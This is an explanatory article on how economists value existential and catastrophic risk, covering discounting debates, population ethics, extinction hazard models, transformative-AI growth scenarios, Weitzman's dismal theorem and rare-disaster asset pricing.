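# Economic methods applied to existential risk, global priorities and AI forecasting

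## The questions and the economic tools used on them

Economics is the study of how people and societies divide limited resources among competing ends. Since the 1970s a small number of economists have applied its methods to dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. They want to know how likely such a catastrophe is and how much the world would lose. Philosophers and economists have been equally active in related work on which problems deserve money first when nobody can afford to solve them all. More recently, economists have asked when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy, and by how much.

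These questions overlap. A government setting a budget for preventing pandemics has to estimate how likely a pandemic is, how much damage it would do and what the same money could do elsewhere. AI complicates this further because it may both speed up growth and raise the risk of catastrophe.

### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second category might include a permanent worldwide tyranny. However, a law on catastrophic risk that the United States Congress passed in 2022 limits the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*.

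A global catastrophic risk has a lower threshold than an existential risk. The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives a common definition: a threat that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people) or have a comparable social impact. The usual candidates are pandemics, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and new technologies.

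Humanity could recover from most catastrophes, as Europe did after the Black Death killed about one person in three. Extinction is permanent, so the loss includes all the welfare that would have come later. For this reason, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, treats extinction as a separate economic category rather than a very deep recession.

Global priorities research is academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. In an earlier agenda for the Oxford institute, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues place it between economics and philosophy. Protection against catastrophe is a natural subject for this research. Such protection benefits people in every country and people not yet born, whether or not they pay for it, so the institute's economists expect markets and governments to provide far too little of it.

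Transformative AI is AI that changes living standards, growth or human survival on a very large scale. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularized the term. Its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) applies it to AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of Karnofsky's more concrete tests, AI would probably qualify if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, unaided and at a similar cost. It would not need to be conscious or have every human ability.

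People have used the term "transformative AI" loosely ever since, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complained early on in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) still compares it to the Industrial Revolution, but with far greater speed and scope. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, instead set a numerical threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1.5 percent a year, the threshold would be 4.5 to 7.5 percent. Such growth would be extraordinary, but far below the 30 percent a year that economists often have in mind when they speak of explosive growth. Because definitions differ this much, two forecasters who expect much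 the same future can give very different dates for transformative AI.

### Putting a value on losses and risks

An extra pound does more for a poor family than for a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Utility is a number for how well off someone is, and marginal utility is the gain from one more unit of money or consumption. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, made up some figures to illustrate it:

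| Family income per year | Total utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 |

The step from 2 to 3 takes £50. The step from 7 to 8 takes £3,000.

The same figures can show how economists handle risk. Suppose a family with £1,000 a year faces a one-in-four chance that its income will fall to £150. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. A certain income of £500 also gives a utility of 5, so the most the family would pay to remove the risk is £500 a year. Economists call this amount its willingness to pay. It is more than double the average loss of £212.50 a year because losing a pound reduces utility much more when income is low than when it is high.

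Most models replace the table with a formula, in which the marginal utility of consumption *c* is *c*^(−η). The exponent η (eta) is relative risk aversion. Doubling people's consumption halves the value to them of one more pound if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. Ramsey's figures fit η = 1 between £500 and £2,000, where each doubling of income adds one unit of utility. A higher η means a greater dislike of gambles. In most models it also means more weight on the poor relative to the rich, and on the present relative to a richer future. Economists argue so much about the size of η partly because it affects all three.

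When the loss is a life rather than income, economists use the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and each would pay $5,000 to remove it, together they would pay $5 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $5 million. This number summarises what people pay for small reductions in risk. It is not the price of a particular person, and it is a poor guide to what someone would pay to escape certain death, because nobody can pay more than they can raise.

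The same reasoning applies to extinction. A 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies is, for each person, a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. A country of 10 million people like those in the example would pay up to $50 billion to remove that risk, even without counting future generations. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, the economist Charles Jones has made an argument of this type about AI. The $50 billion is only a ceiling. Whether the country should spend the money depends on whether any programme would remove the risk, and people's willingness to pay is not evidence that one would.

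### Risk that returns every year

Many of these dangers do not come once and go away. The hazard rate, δ (delta), is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays constant, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

S(t) = e^(−δt).

At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6, which is a hazard rate of about 0.18 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the century.

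The Australian Treasury lecture includes a standard way to fit survival into an account of social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt.

Welfare *W* is the expected sum, over all future time, of the utility *u* that people get from consumption *c*. The term *S* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Pure time preference, ρ (rho), is the rate at which future welfare is discounted only because it comes later. If the extinction hazard rate is a constant δ (delta), the expected value of *S* at time *t* is e^(−δt). Multiplying this by the time preference factor e^(−ρt) gives a combined discount factor of e^(−(ρ+δ)t). A planner who sets ρ to zero to give future people full weight will still discount their welfare at the rate δ, because they may never exist.

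The value of a safety measure depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose utility is one unit a year, ρ is zero and the hazard rate δ is 0.1 percent a year. Expected total welfare is then 1/δ, or 1,000 units. A policy that halves the hazard rate forever doubles the total to 2,000. If the policy halves it for only a century and the old rate then returns, the total is about 1,049. The permanent policy therefore adds about twenty times as much welfare as the temporary one, even though their effects are identical for the first hundred years.

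### Output and the limits on it

For questions about AI and growth, economists start from a production function, a formula that links a country's output to its inputs. A common version is

Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6,

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, software) and *L* is labour. The exponents match a country in which workers receive 60 percent of income. *A* is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. A 10 percent rise in *A* raises output by 10 percent, whereas a 10 percent rise in labour alone raises it by about 6 percent.

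Statisticians calculate the growth of *A* indirectly, as the output growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, which is why the research organisation RAND calls it the "residual". If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, the residual is 3 − 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 percent. Economists usually treat it as a proxy for technological progress, though it also includes any error in measuring the inputs.

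Much of the dispute about AI and growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers increase its quantity relative to the other's by σ percent. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a large collection of tasks, each done by workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but substitution between tasks is harder, and they set σ between tasks at 0.5.

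Applying their formula to a toy economy shows the effect of that choice. The economy has two tasks that each account for half of spending, and AI multiplies the output of one while the output of the other stays the same.

| σ | Total output if AI does 10 times as much of one task | Total output if AI does 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
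| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, progress on the first task can at most double the economy, because the scarce task limits total output. If σ is 2, there is no such limit. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ range from below one to above one, so they are consistent with either outcome.

### How the field developed

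Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount the enjoyment of later generations, calling the practice "ethically indefensible", and concluded that a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, far more than anyone would normally suggest. The calculation assumed a community that lasts for ever and never loses its savings to misfortune, and Ramsey named future wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor left out. Few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found Ramsey's paper convincing. According to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, the paper was forgotten for about thirty-five years, until economists took it up again in the 1960s.

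Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, added the missing disasters to a model of this kind. In it, society consumes a good such as nuclear energy, whose waste builds up over time. If the waste passes an unknown threshold, consumption falls to zero. Cropper multiplied the utility of consumption by the probability that no catastrophe occurs, as with the survival term above, but made that probability depend on society's choices. The model could have several best long-run levels of pollution, or none, whereas ordinary pollution models of the time had one.

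Climate change then dominated the economics of catastrophe. From the 2000s, economists debated how to discount damage centuries away and how to treat small chances of extreme warming. Martin Weitzman published a much-discussed theorem on the second problem in 2009. Some economists extended the value of a statistical life to a "value of a statistical civilisation", meaning the cost of premature human extinction. As late as 2024, the Global Priorities Institute described the economic literature on catastrophes as small and almost entirely about climate.

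The turn to AI began with a 2017 conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network. The resulting 2019 book dealt mainly with narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount that for a successor conference in September 2025 they told contributors to suspend disbelief, assume AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and work out what would follow in their own specialities. The research agenda of the same year has nine headings, which now include safety risks as well as growth, innovation and income distribution.

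### Different kinds of evidence

Economic theory generally works by making assumptions, in this case about the technology, and working out the consequences. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, but whether they hold is a separate question. Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios in which AI raises American output in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent compared with what it would otherwise be, and they explicitly attach no probability to any of them.

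To choose between such scenarios, economists need to estimate the assumptions behind them from data such as historical records, company accounts and workplace experiments. Data are most useful when events repeat. The Australian Treasury lecture puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, a figure reliable enough to price insurance. No comparable record exists for human extinction or for machines that can do most jobs.

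When there is little historical data, researchers often study what people believe. They can survey experts or the public, or study the prices of bonds and shares, which move with investors' expectations. Both methods yield probabilities and dates that no model could supply by itself, but these estimates reflect beliefs, which can be wrong even when widely held.

Mixing these kinds of evidence makes it easy to count the same thing twice. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will adopt it. When the researchers fed the median answers into the model, the result was close to the middle scenario. The exercise translates the public's expectations about AI into expectations about output and jobs, but the match with the middle scenario isn't evidence that the public or the model is right.

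## Discount rates and people not yet born

Most of the people who would lose from human extinction are not yet alive. Economic estimates of that loss therefore depend on the discount rate applied to future benefits, and on whether someone who never exists has lost anything.

### The Ramsey rule

At a discount rate of *r*, a pound that arrives in *t* years is worth e^(−rt) pounds today. Ramsey's work on saving leads to a simple formula for *r*. Suppose consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is c₀e^(gt). A planner can give up £1 of consumption now in return for e^(rt) pounds in *t* years. With marginal utility c^(−η), the pound given up costs c₀^(−η) units of utility. Each pound that comes back adds (c₀e^(gt))^(−η) units, which pure time preference reduces by the factor e^(−ρt). The exchange breaks even when

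c₀^(−η) = e^(rt) · e^(−ρt) · c₀^(−η) · e^(−ηgt).

Cancelling c₀^(−η) leaves rt − ρt − ηgt = 0, or

r = ρ + ηg.

Under the Ramsey rule, the discount rate is pure time preference plus the wealth effect, η*g*. If growth is 2 percent and η is 1, an extra pound does about 2 percent less good for each year of delay, because the people who receive it are richer. If people are getting poorer, *g* is negative and a future pound can be worth more than a present one.

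The wealth effect applies to money, but it is much less clear that it applies to lives. For this reason the British government has discounted health benefits at 1.5 percent a year instead of its usual 3.5 percent. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a report for the British Treasury, recommends dropping the separate rate and letting the money value of health rise with incomes, which has much the same effect. Discounting lives as if they were money gives absurd results. At 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people alive today, as the Australian Treasury lecture points out. The welfare formula in the previous section has no ηg term because it adds up utility rather than money.

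### Stern against Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for fast and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist, replied that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Stern's central rate at 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5 percent. At Stern's rate, £1 million of climate damage in 100 years counts as about £247,000 today, compared with £11,000 at Nordhaus's rate.

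Stern set η at 1 and ρ at 0.1 percent, assumed growth of 1.3 percent, and defended the low ρ on ethical grounds. Nordhaus started from the returns investors earn in practice and chose a higher ρ and η to match them.

The case for using market rates rests on what the money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a climate project returns 2 percent a year while ordinary investments return 5 percent. After 50 years, £1 million would grow to £2.7 million in the project and £12.2 million in the investments, so a government that chooses the project seems to leave future generations poorer. Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, base their rates on such returns to capital and arrive at about 8 percent for advanced countries.

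There is no single market rate. *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022) cites average real returns in 16 countries between 1870 and 2015 of about 1 percent on short-term government debt and 7 percent on shares. Most of that gap is a reward for bearing risk. The case for discounting at a market rate also assumes that somebody would invest the money and keep it invested for later generations, who cannot trade in today's markets. It fits extinction especially badly, because a larger fund may compensate descendants for a hotter planet, but extinction would leave no descendants to receive the money.

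The ethical case for a ρ near zero is that a person's date of birth does not affect how much their welfare matters. Ramsey held this view, as did the economists Pigou and Harrod. One objection is that governments should respect people's own preferences, which include impatience, but impatience about one's own pleasures is a weak reason to discount somebody else's. Another is that people may favour those close to them, which would justify some preference for children and grandchildren but hardly a constant yearly rate forever. A more practical worry is that a low ρ can require enormous sacrifices from people alive today. Ramsey calculated that a family should save more than half its income. A higher η reduces the sacrifice when later generations will be richer.

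### What experts recommend

In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey in which more than 2,000 economists named a discount rate for climate policy. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a mean of about 4 percent. Drupp and colleagues later approached 627 people who had published on discounting, and 185 gave figures. Their median rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable. The most common answer for ρ, the rate of pure time preference, was zero, and the median was 0.5 percent.

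The agreement on 2 percent does not come from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values of ρ, η and growth into the rule, the average result was about 3.5 percent, more than a percentage point above the average rate the experts recommended. Many experts commented that the simple rule leaves out uncertainty and the growing scarcity of natural goods.

Philosophers recommend a similar rate but favour different values for its components. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, sent the same questions to 46 philosophers. Only 11 named a discount rate, but their mean matched the economists' at 2.27 percent. The philosophers' median rate of pure time preference (ρ) was lower, at 0.075 percent, and their median elasticity of marginal utility (η) was higher, at 1.25 compared with the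 economists' 1. In a standard climate model, the two differences cancelled out.

They would not cancel out for extinction, because the wealth effect drops out and what matters is how much future welfare counts. Welfare a thousand years from now keeps 47 percent of its weight with a ρ of 0.075 percent, but less than 1 percent with a ρ of 0.5 percent. Two groups that agree on climate policy could therefore disagree greatly about the value of preventing extinction.

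In a more recent survey by Gollier and colleagues, about three-quarters of economists said they would vary the rate with a project's riskiness. Projects that bring most of their benefits in bad times, such as spare intensive care beds, would get a lower rate than a railway. Freeman and Groom propose 3 percent for ordinary British projects and 1.5 percent for those that, like pandemic preparedness, protect society against severe shocks. The Treasury has said it will cut its main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, according to the American radio station WDEZ.

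### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Weitzman showed in 1998 that not knowing the right discount rate is itself a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. The correct procedure is to average the present values that the possible rates produce, and not the rates themselves. Gollier and colleagues write the resulting effective rate as

r_t = −(1/t) · ln E[e^(−rt)],

where E is the average over the possible values of *r*. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. The table gives the present value of £1,000.

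| Years ahead | At 1% | At 5% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £905 | £607 | £756 | 2.8% |
| 30 | £741 | £223 | £482 | 2.4% |
| 100 | £368 | £7 | £187 | 1.7% |
| 300 | £50 | less than 1p | £25 | 1.2% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, the effective rate starts near 3 percent, the average of the two. For a benefit 100 years away, nearly all the expected present value comes from the 1 percent case, because a 5 percent rate discounts the benefit to almost nothing. Over very long periods, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that anyone considers possible.

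Tol (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, applies the same logic to differences between people. Using the estimated preferences of 79,273 individuals in 76 countries, Tol finds that accounting for these differences greatly increases the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. This is a bigger step than Weitzman's because one person's impatience is not evidence about the right rate for everybody. Averaging over people therefore needs its own ethical defence.

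Weitzman's result also depends on the uncertainty being permanent. In the table, one rate turns out to be right and applies for ever. If growth instead varied randomly from year to year, good and bad years would tend to offset each other and the effective rate would hardly fall. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations didn't persist enough to lower the rate much. Only the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth had a larger effect, lowering the rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

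Britain has used declining discount rates since 2003. Before the latest review, the schedule was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. Freeman and Groom would not use a schedule beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in the assumptions then greatly change the result. They would have analysts estimate the effects on welfare directly instead.

### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

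The risk of extinction discounts future welfare just as ρ does, so a fuller version of the Ramsey rule adds the hazard rate δ:

r = ρ + δ + ηg.

Stern's 0.1 percent allowed for this risk, not for impatience. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad. A constant annual hazard rate of 0.1 percent gives humanity an expected 1,000 more years, and 0.01 percent gives it 10,000. Someone who finds the two rates equally likely should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a single rate of about 0.018 percent, much closer to the lower rate, as in Weitzman's example.

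HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses a much larger number, adding 1 percent a year for "catastrophic risk". If this were all extinction risk, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the century. But Freeman and Groom explain that the term combines existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They would keep the 1 percent but justify it as an allowance for most public projects bringing the least benefit when the economy does badly.

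The hazard rate also differs from ρ in that policy can change it. An analyst who holds δ fixed when valuing an asteroid defence programme assumes that the programme does not reduce the risk.

### Who counts in the loss

The Global Priorities Institute notes that most welfare economics compares outcomes for a fixed set of people. Extinction changes how many people ever live, so evaluating it requires a rule for comparing populations of different sizes.

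The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined one war that kills 99 percent of humanity and another that kills everyone. On the total view, which adds up the welfare of everybody who ever lives, the second war is far worse because it also prevents every later life. If humanity could expect ten more centuries with 10 billion lives in each, extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, about twelve times the number of people alive today. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not worse off. The second war is then worse mainly because it kills another 80 million people.

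Each view has an awkward consequence. The total view implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The strict person-affecting view makes even climate policy difficult to justify, because large policies affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. People born in a damaged world would not have existed under the better policy, so it is hard to say that the damage made them worse off.

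Economists have proposed rules that lie between these views. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed critical-level utilitarianism, in which social welfare is

W = Σ(uᵢ − α).

Under critical-level utilitarianism, an extra life improves the world only if its lifetime welfare exceeds a critical level. If that level is zero, this is the total view. If it is 2, a life with welfare of 10 adds 8, while a life with welfare of 1 subtracts 1. A positive critical level avoids preferring an enormous, barely happy population to a smaller, happier one, but it implies that extinction would be an improvement if future lives fell below that level. Partha Dasgupta has argued for counting possible future people while giving more weight to those who already exist, which reduces the loss from extinction without eliminating it.

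Aurélie Méjean and co-authors used a climate model in which warming can cause extinction, and varied how much value society places on having a larger population. They found that a stronger preference for large populations generally favours more ambitious climate policy. Population ethics can therefore change a policy recommendation even when the science and the discount rate stay the same. It is not always decisive, since some calculations that ignore future generations also support large spending to prevent extinction.

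### When high risk lowers the value of safety

Many people who give future generations full weight conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, especially if the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view for the sake of argument and sets aside pure time preference, but reaches a very different conclusion.

Let each century of human life have the same value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *p* in every century.

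1. The expected value of the future is v(1−p)/p. With a risk of 20 percent per century this is only 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1 percent it is 999*v*.
2. An action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fp*.
3. Surviving secures this century's value plus the expected value of the centuries after it, which together come to v/p.
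4. The action is therefore worth fp × v/p = f × v.

The risk *p* cancels out because, when it is higher, the action removes more risk but the future after survival is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is therefore worth the same as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

This limits astronomical claims, but the value at stake can still be large. If 10 billion people live through the century, reducing the century's existential risk by a thousandth is worth as much as 10 million whole lives. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be very good value.

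Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If the risk is 20 percent per century, a policy that cuts it by a tenth in every future century is still worth only five-ninths of *v*. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20 percent per century and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2 percent. In these cases, reducing the risk is worth less if the risk is assumed to be higher.

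The most important reply is the time of perils: risk may be high now and fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Surviving this century would then open up a very long future. Thorstad's formula gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the current risk is 20 percent:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
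| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the dangerous period must be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad doubts either is likely. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 over the coming century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad also questions a growth model that implies a time of perils, and leaves open whether advanced AI could end the danger.

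These doubts would need to be very strong to restore the original result. Suppose someone gives the best case in the table only a 10 percent chance and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent forever. The action is then worth about 16*v* on average, 160 times its value under constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad's algebra is correct, but it supports a low value only for someone nearly certain that risk will stay high.

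### How long an influence lasts

The philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether actions today make a lasting difference. A policy may save humanity from one disaster, only for another to destroy it later. Or another civilisation might eventually have taken humanity's place without the policy, which would make the rescue matter less. If events that erase the difference arrive at a constant rate *k* per year, the expected effect after *t* years is multiplied by e^(−kt). *k* therefore works like a discount rate, even for someone who gives future people full weight.

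If every year has equal value and an action's influence ends at a constant annual rate *k*, its expected total effect is proportional to 1/*k*. At 1 percent a year the influence lasts 100 years on average, and at 0.01 percent it lasts 10,000. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The volume it has settled grows with the cube of time, and if value is proportional to that volume, the total is proportional to 1/*k*⁴. Making *k* ten times smaller then multiplies the total by 10,000.

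In such a model, a small probability that influence is very persistent can outweigh everything else. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people are reluctant to act on such probabilities. Thorstad also doubts the growth assumption, because demographers project that the human population will shrink, and expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has an 11 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years.

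## Theories of rare and extreme disasters

How much a distant loss counts today depends on the discount rate and the size of the loss. For many years, climate economists paid little attention to the largest possible losses.

### How climate models treated extreme warming

DICE, which Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s, is the best-known model linking economic growth to the climate. Like most such models, it turns warming into lost output with a simple damage function. If the world warms by *T* degrees Celsius, the share of consumption that remains is

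1 / (1 + aT²).

Modellers choose *a* to give a plausible loss at 2 or 3 degrees, usually a few percent, and then apply the formula to any temperature. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, saw no better reason for the quadratic form than economists' familiarity with it, and preferred e^(−bT²). In the table, both formulas are calibrated to give a loss of 2.5 percent at 3 degrees.

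| Warming | Consumption lost, quadratic form | Consumption lost, exponential form |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5°C | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 10°C | 22% | 25% |
| 20°C | 53% | 68% |
| 30°C | 72% | 92% |

No one could distinguish the two forms using data on moderate warming. Both also imply losses that seem mild at 10 degrees of warming, which Weitzman expected to cause mass extinctions of species. Under the quadratic form, about 13 years of growth at 2 percent a year would make up the loss.

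Stern argued that damages in DICE rise too slowly at high temperatures, and that they reduce output in the year they occur but have little effect on the growth of the knowledge and capital that later output depends on. He also criticised standard runs for using a single best guess of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. When Stern and a colleague changed all three features, the optimal policy in DICE became strong controls on emissions instead of the modest ones Nordhaus had found.

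### The dismal theorem

Weitzman focused on uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Pooling 22 studies, he estimated a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7 degrees and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 10. When he included gases that warming would release from permafrost and other natural stores, these thresholds rose to roughly 10 and 20 degrees. He called the figures "unbelievably crude", and they look high today. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that climate sensitivity is between 2 and 5 degrees. But the theorem does not depend on Weitzman's figures, since it concerns how little can be learned about very rare events from limited data.

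Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, so that *y* = −1 means a fall to 37 percent. If *f*(*y*) is the probability density of *y*, expected marginal utility is

∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

This is also, apart from time preference, the amount of consumption that society would give up now for one certain unit in the future.

1. Suppose *y* follows a normal distribution with a known variance s². As *y* falls, *f*(*y*) shrinks like e^(−y²/2s²), which is faster than e^(−ηy) grows. The integral is finite.
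2. Now suppose that nobody knows the variance and researchers must estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible variances produces a Student's t distribution. It looks almost normal in the middle, but its tails are fat: they shrink only like |y|^(−m), where *m* rises with the amount of data.
3. An exponential eventually outgrows any power. However large *m* is, e^(η|y|) · |y|^(−m) grows without limit as *y* falls, so the integral is infinite.

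More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to keep expected marginal utility finite. Weitzman formalizes this by setting a lower bound on consumption and proving that expected marginal utility rises without limit as the bound approaches zero.

A simpler example shows the same effect. Suppose consumption falls to a half of today's level with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, and in general to 1/2^k with probability 1/2^k. If η is 2, marginal utility at 1/2^k of today's consumption is 4^k times its present value, so each outcome adds 4^k/2^k = 2^k times that value to expected marginal utility. If the outcomes stop at k = 10, where consumption is about a thousandth of today's, expected marginal utility is about 2,000 times its present value. If they continue to k = 20, it is about 2 million times.

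The ten extra outcomes supply 99.9 percent of the total, even though their combined probability is less than 1 in 1,000 and average consumption is about a third of today's with or without them. This large effect occurs only when the tail is fat enough for the given η. If η is 1, adding the ten outcomes only doubles the total, from 10 to 20. If η is 2 but the probabilities are 1/8^k, adding them barely changes the total.

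### What survives the criticism

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives a condition like the one in the example. If the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to c^q, expected marginal utility is finite whenever q + 1 is greater than η. In Weitzman's model, it is infinite for every positive η because the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which allows far deeper falls in consumption.

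With η at 2 and *m* at 20, the product in step 3 keeps shrinking until consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's. The infinity therefore comes from falls in consumption so deep that nobody would survive them.

Nordhaus also objects to the utility function, which makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under this function, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that marginal utility must have an upper limit. With a limit, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify a larger sacrifice than a fat-tailed one.

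Weitzman had anticipated this objection and proposed a finite limit based on the value of survival. Suppose η is 2 and survival is worth *V* times a year's consumption per person. A 0.5 percent chance that everyone dies then reduces expected utility by 0.005*V* units, and giving up a share *w* of consumption reduces utility by 1/(1−w) − 1. To remove the risk, society would give up as much as 33 percent of its consumption if *V* is 100, and as much as 83 percent if *V* is 1,000. The limit makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends heavily on *V*, which nobody can estimate well.

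Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. A decision depends on the difference between acting and not acting, so a disaster that no policy can prevent should not affect it, however terrible. He is right, but the problem remains wherever a policy does affect the tail. Weitzman acknowledged that some remedies, such as nuclear power and engineering the climate, have uncertain tails of their own.

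Nordhaus then looked for evidence of tails fat enough to produce the theorem's result. He found that the ancient climate record sets a high but secure upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that the tail of past consumption collapses is not fat enough. The second finding is weak evidence about unprecedented dangers, because such datasets include only countries that survived to record their losses.

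The economist Antony Millner reviewed the debate in 2013 and thought that only the objection to the utility function held up, since the theorem could be extended to overcome the others. That seems right, and this one objection is enough to reject the infinite result. Weitzman (2011) was already "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

Very unlikely outcomes can still dominate a calculation when the answer is finite. Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of rules on how close to an earthquake fault people can build. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent annual chance, then extend the analysis to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault soon stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the recommendation depends largely on where they stopped.

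### Disasters and share prices

Other economists were using rare disasters to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. In a model that Robert Barro of Harvard developed in 2006, consumption usually fluctuates a little around its trend, with standard deviation *s*. But each year there is a probability *p* of a disaster that cuts it by a fraction *b*. The extra return that investors demand on shares is approximately

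ηs² + p · b · [(1 − b)^(−η) − 1].

Suppose η is 4 and *s* is 2 percent. The first term, for ordinary fluctuations, then justifies an extra return of only 0.16 percentage points. A 2 percent yearly chance of losing a third of consumption adds 2.7 points, because shares would lose value when an extra pound was worth five times as much as usual. Barro estimated the probability and size of disasters from past economic collapses in many countries.

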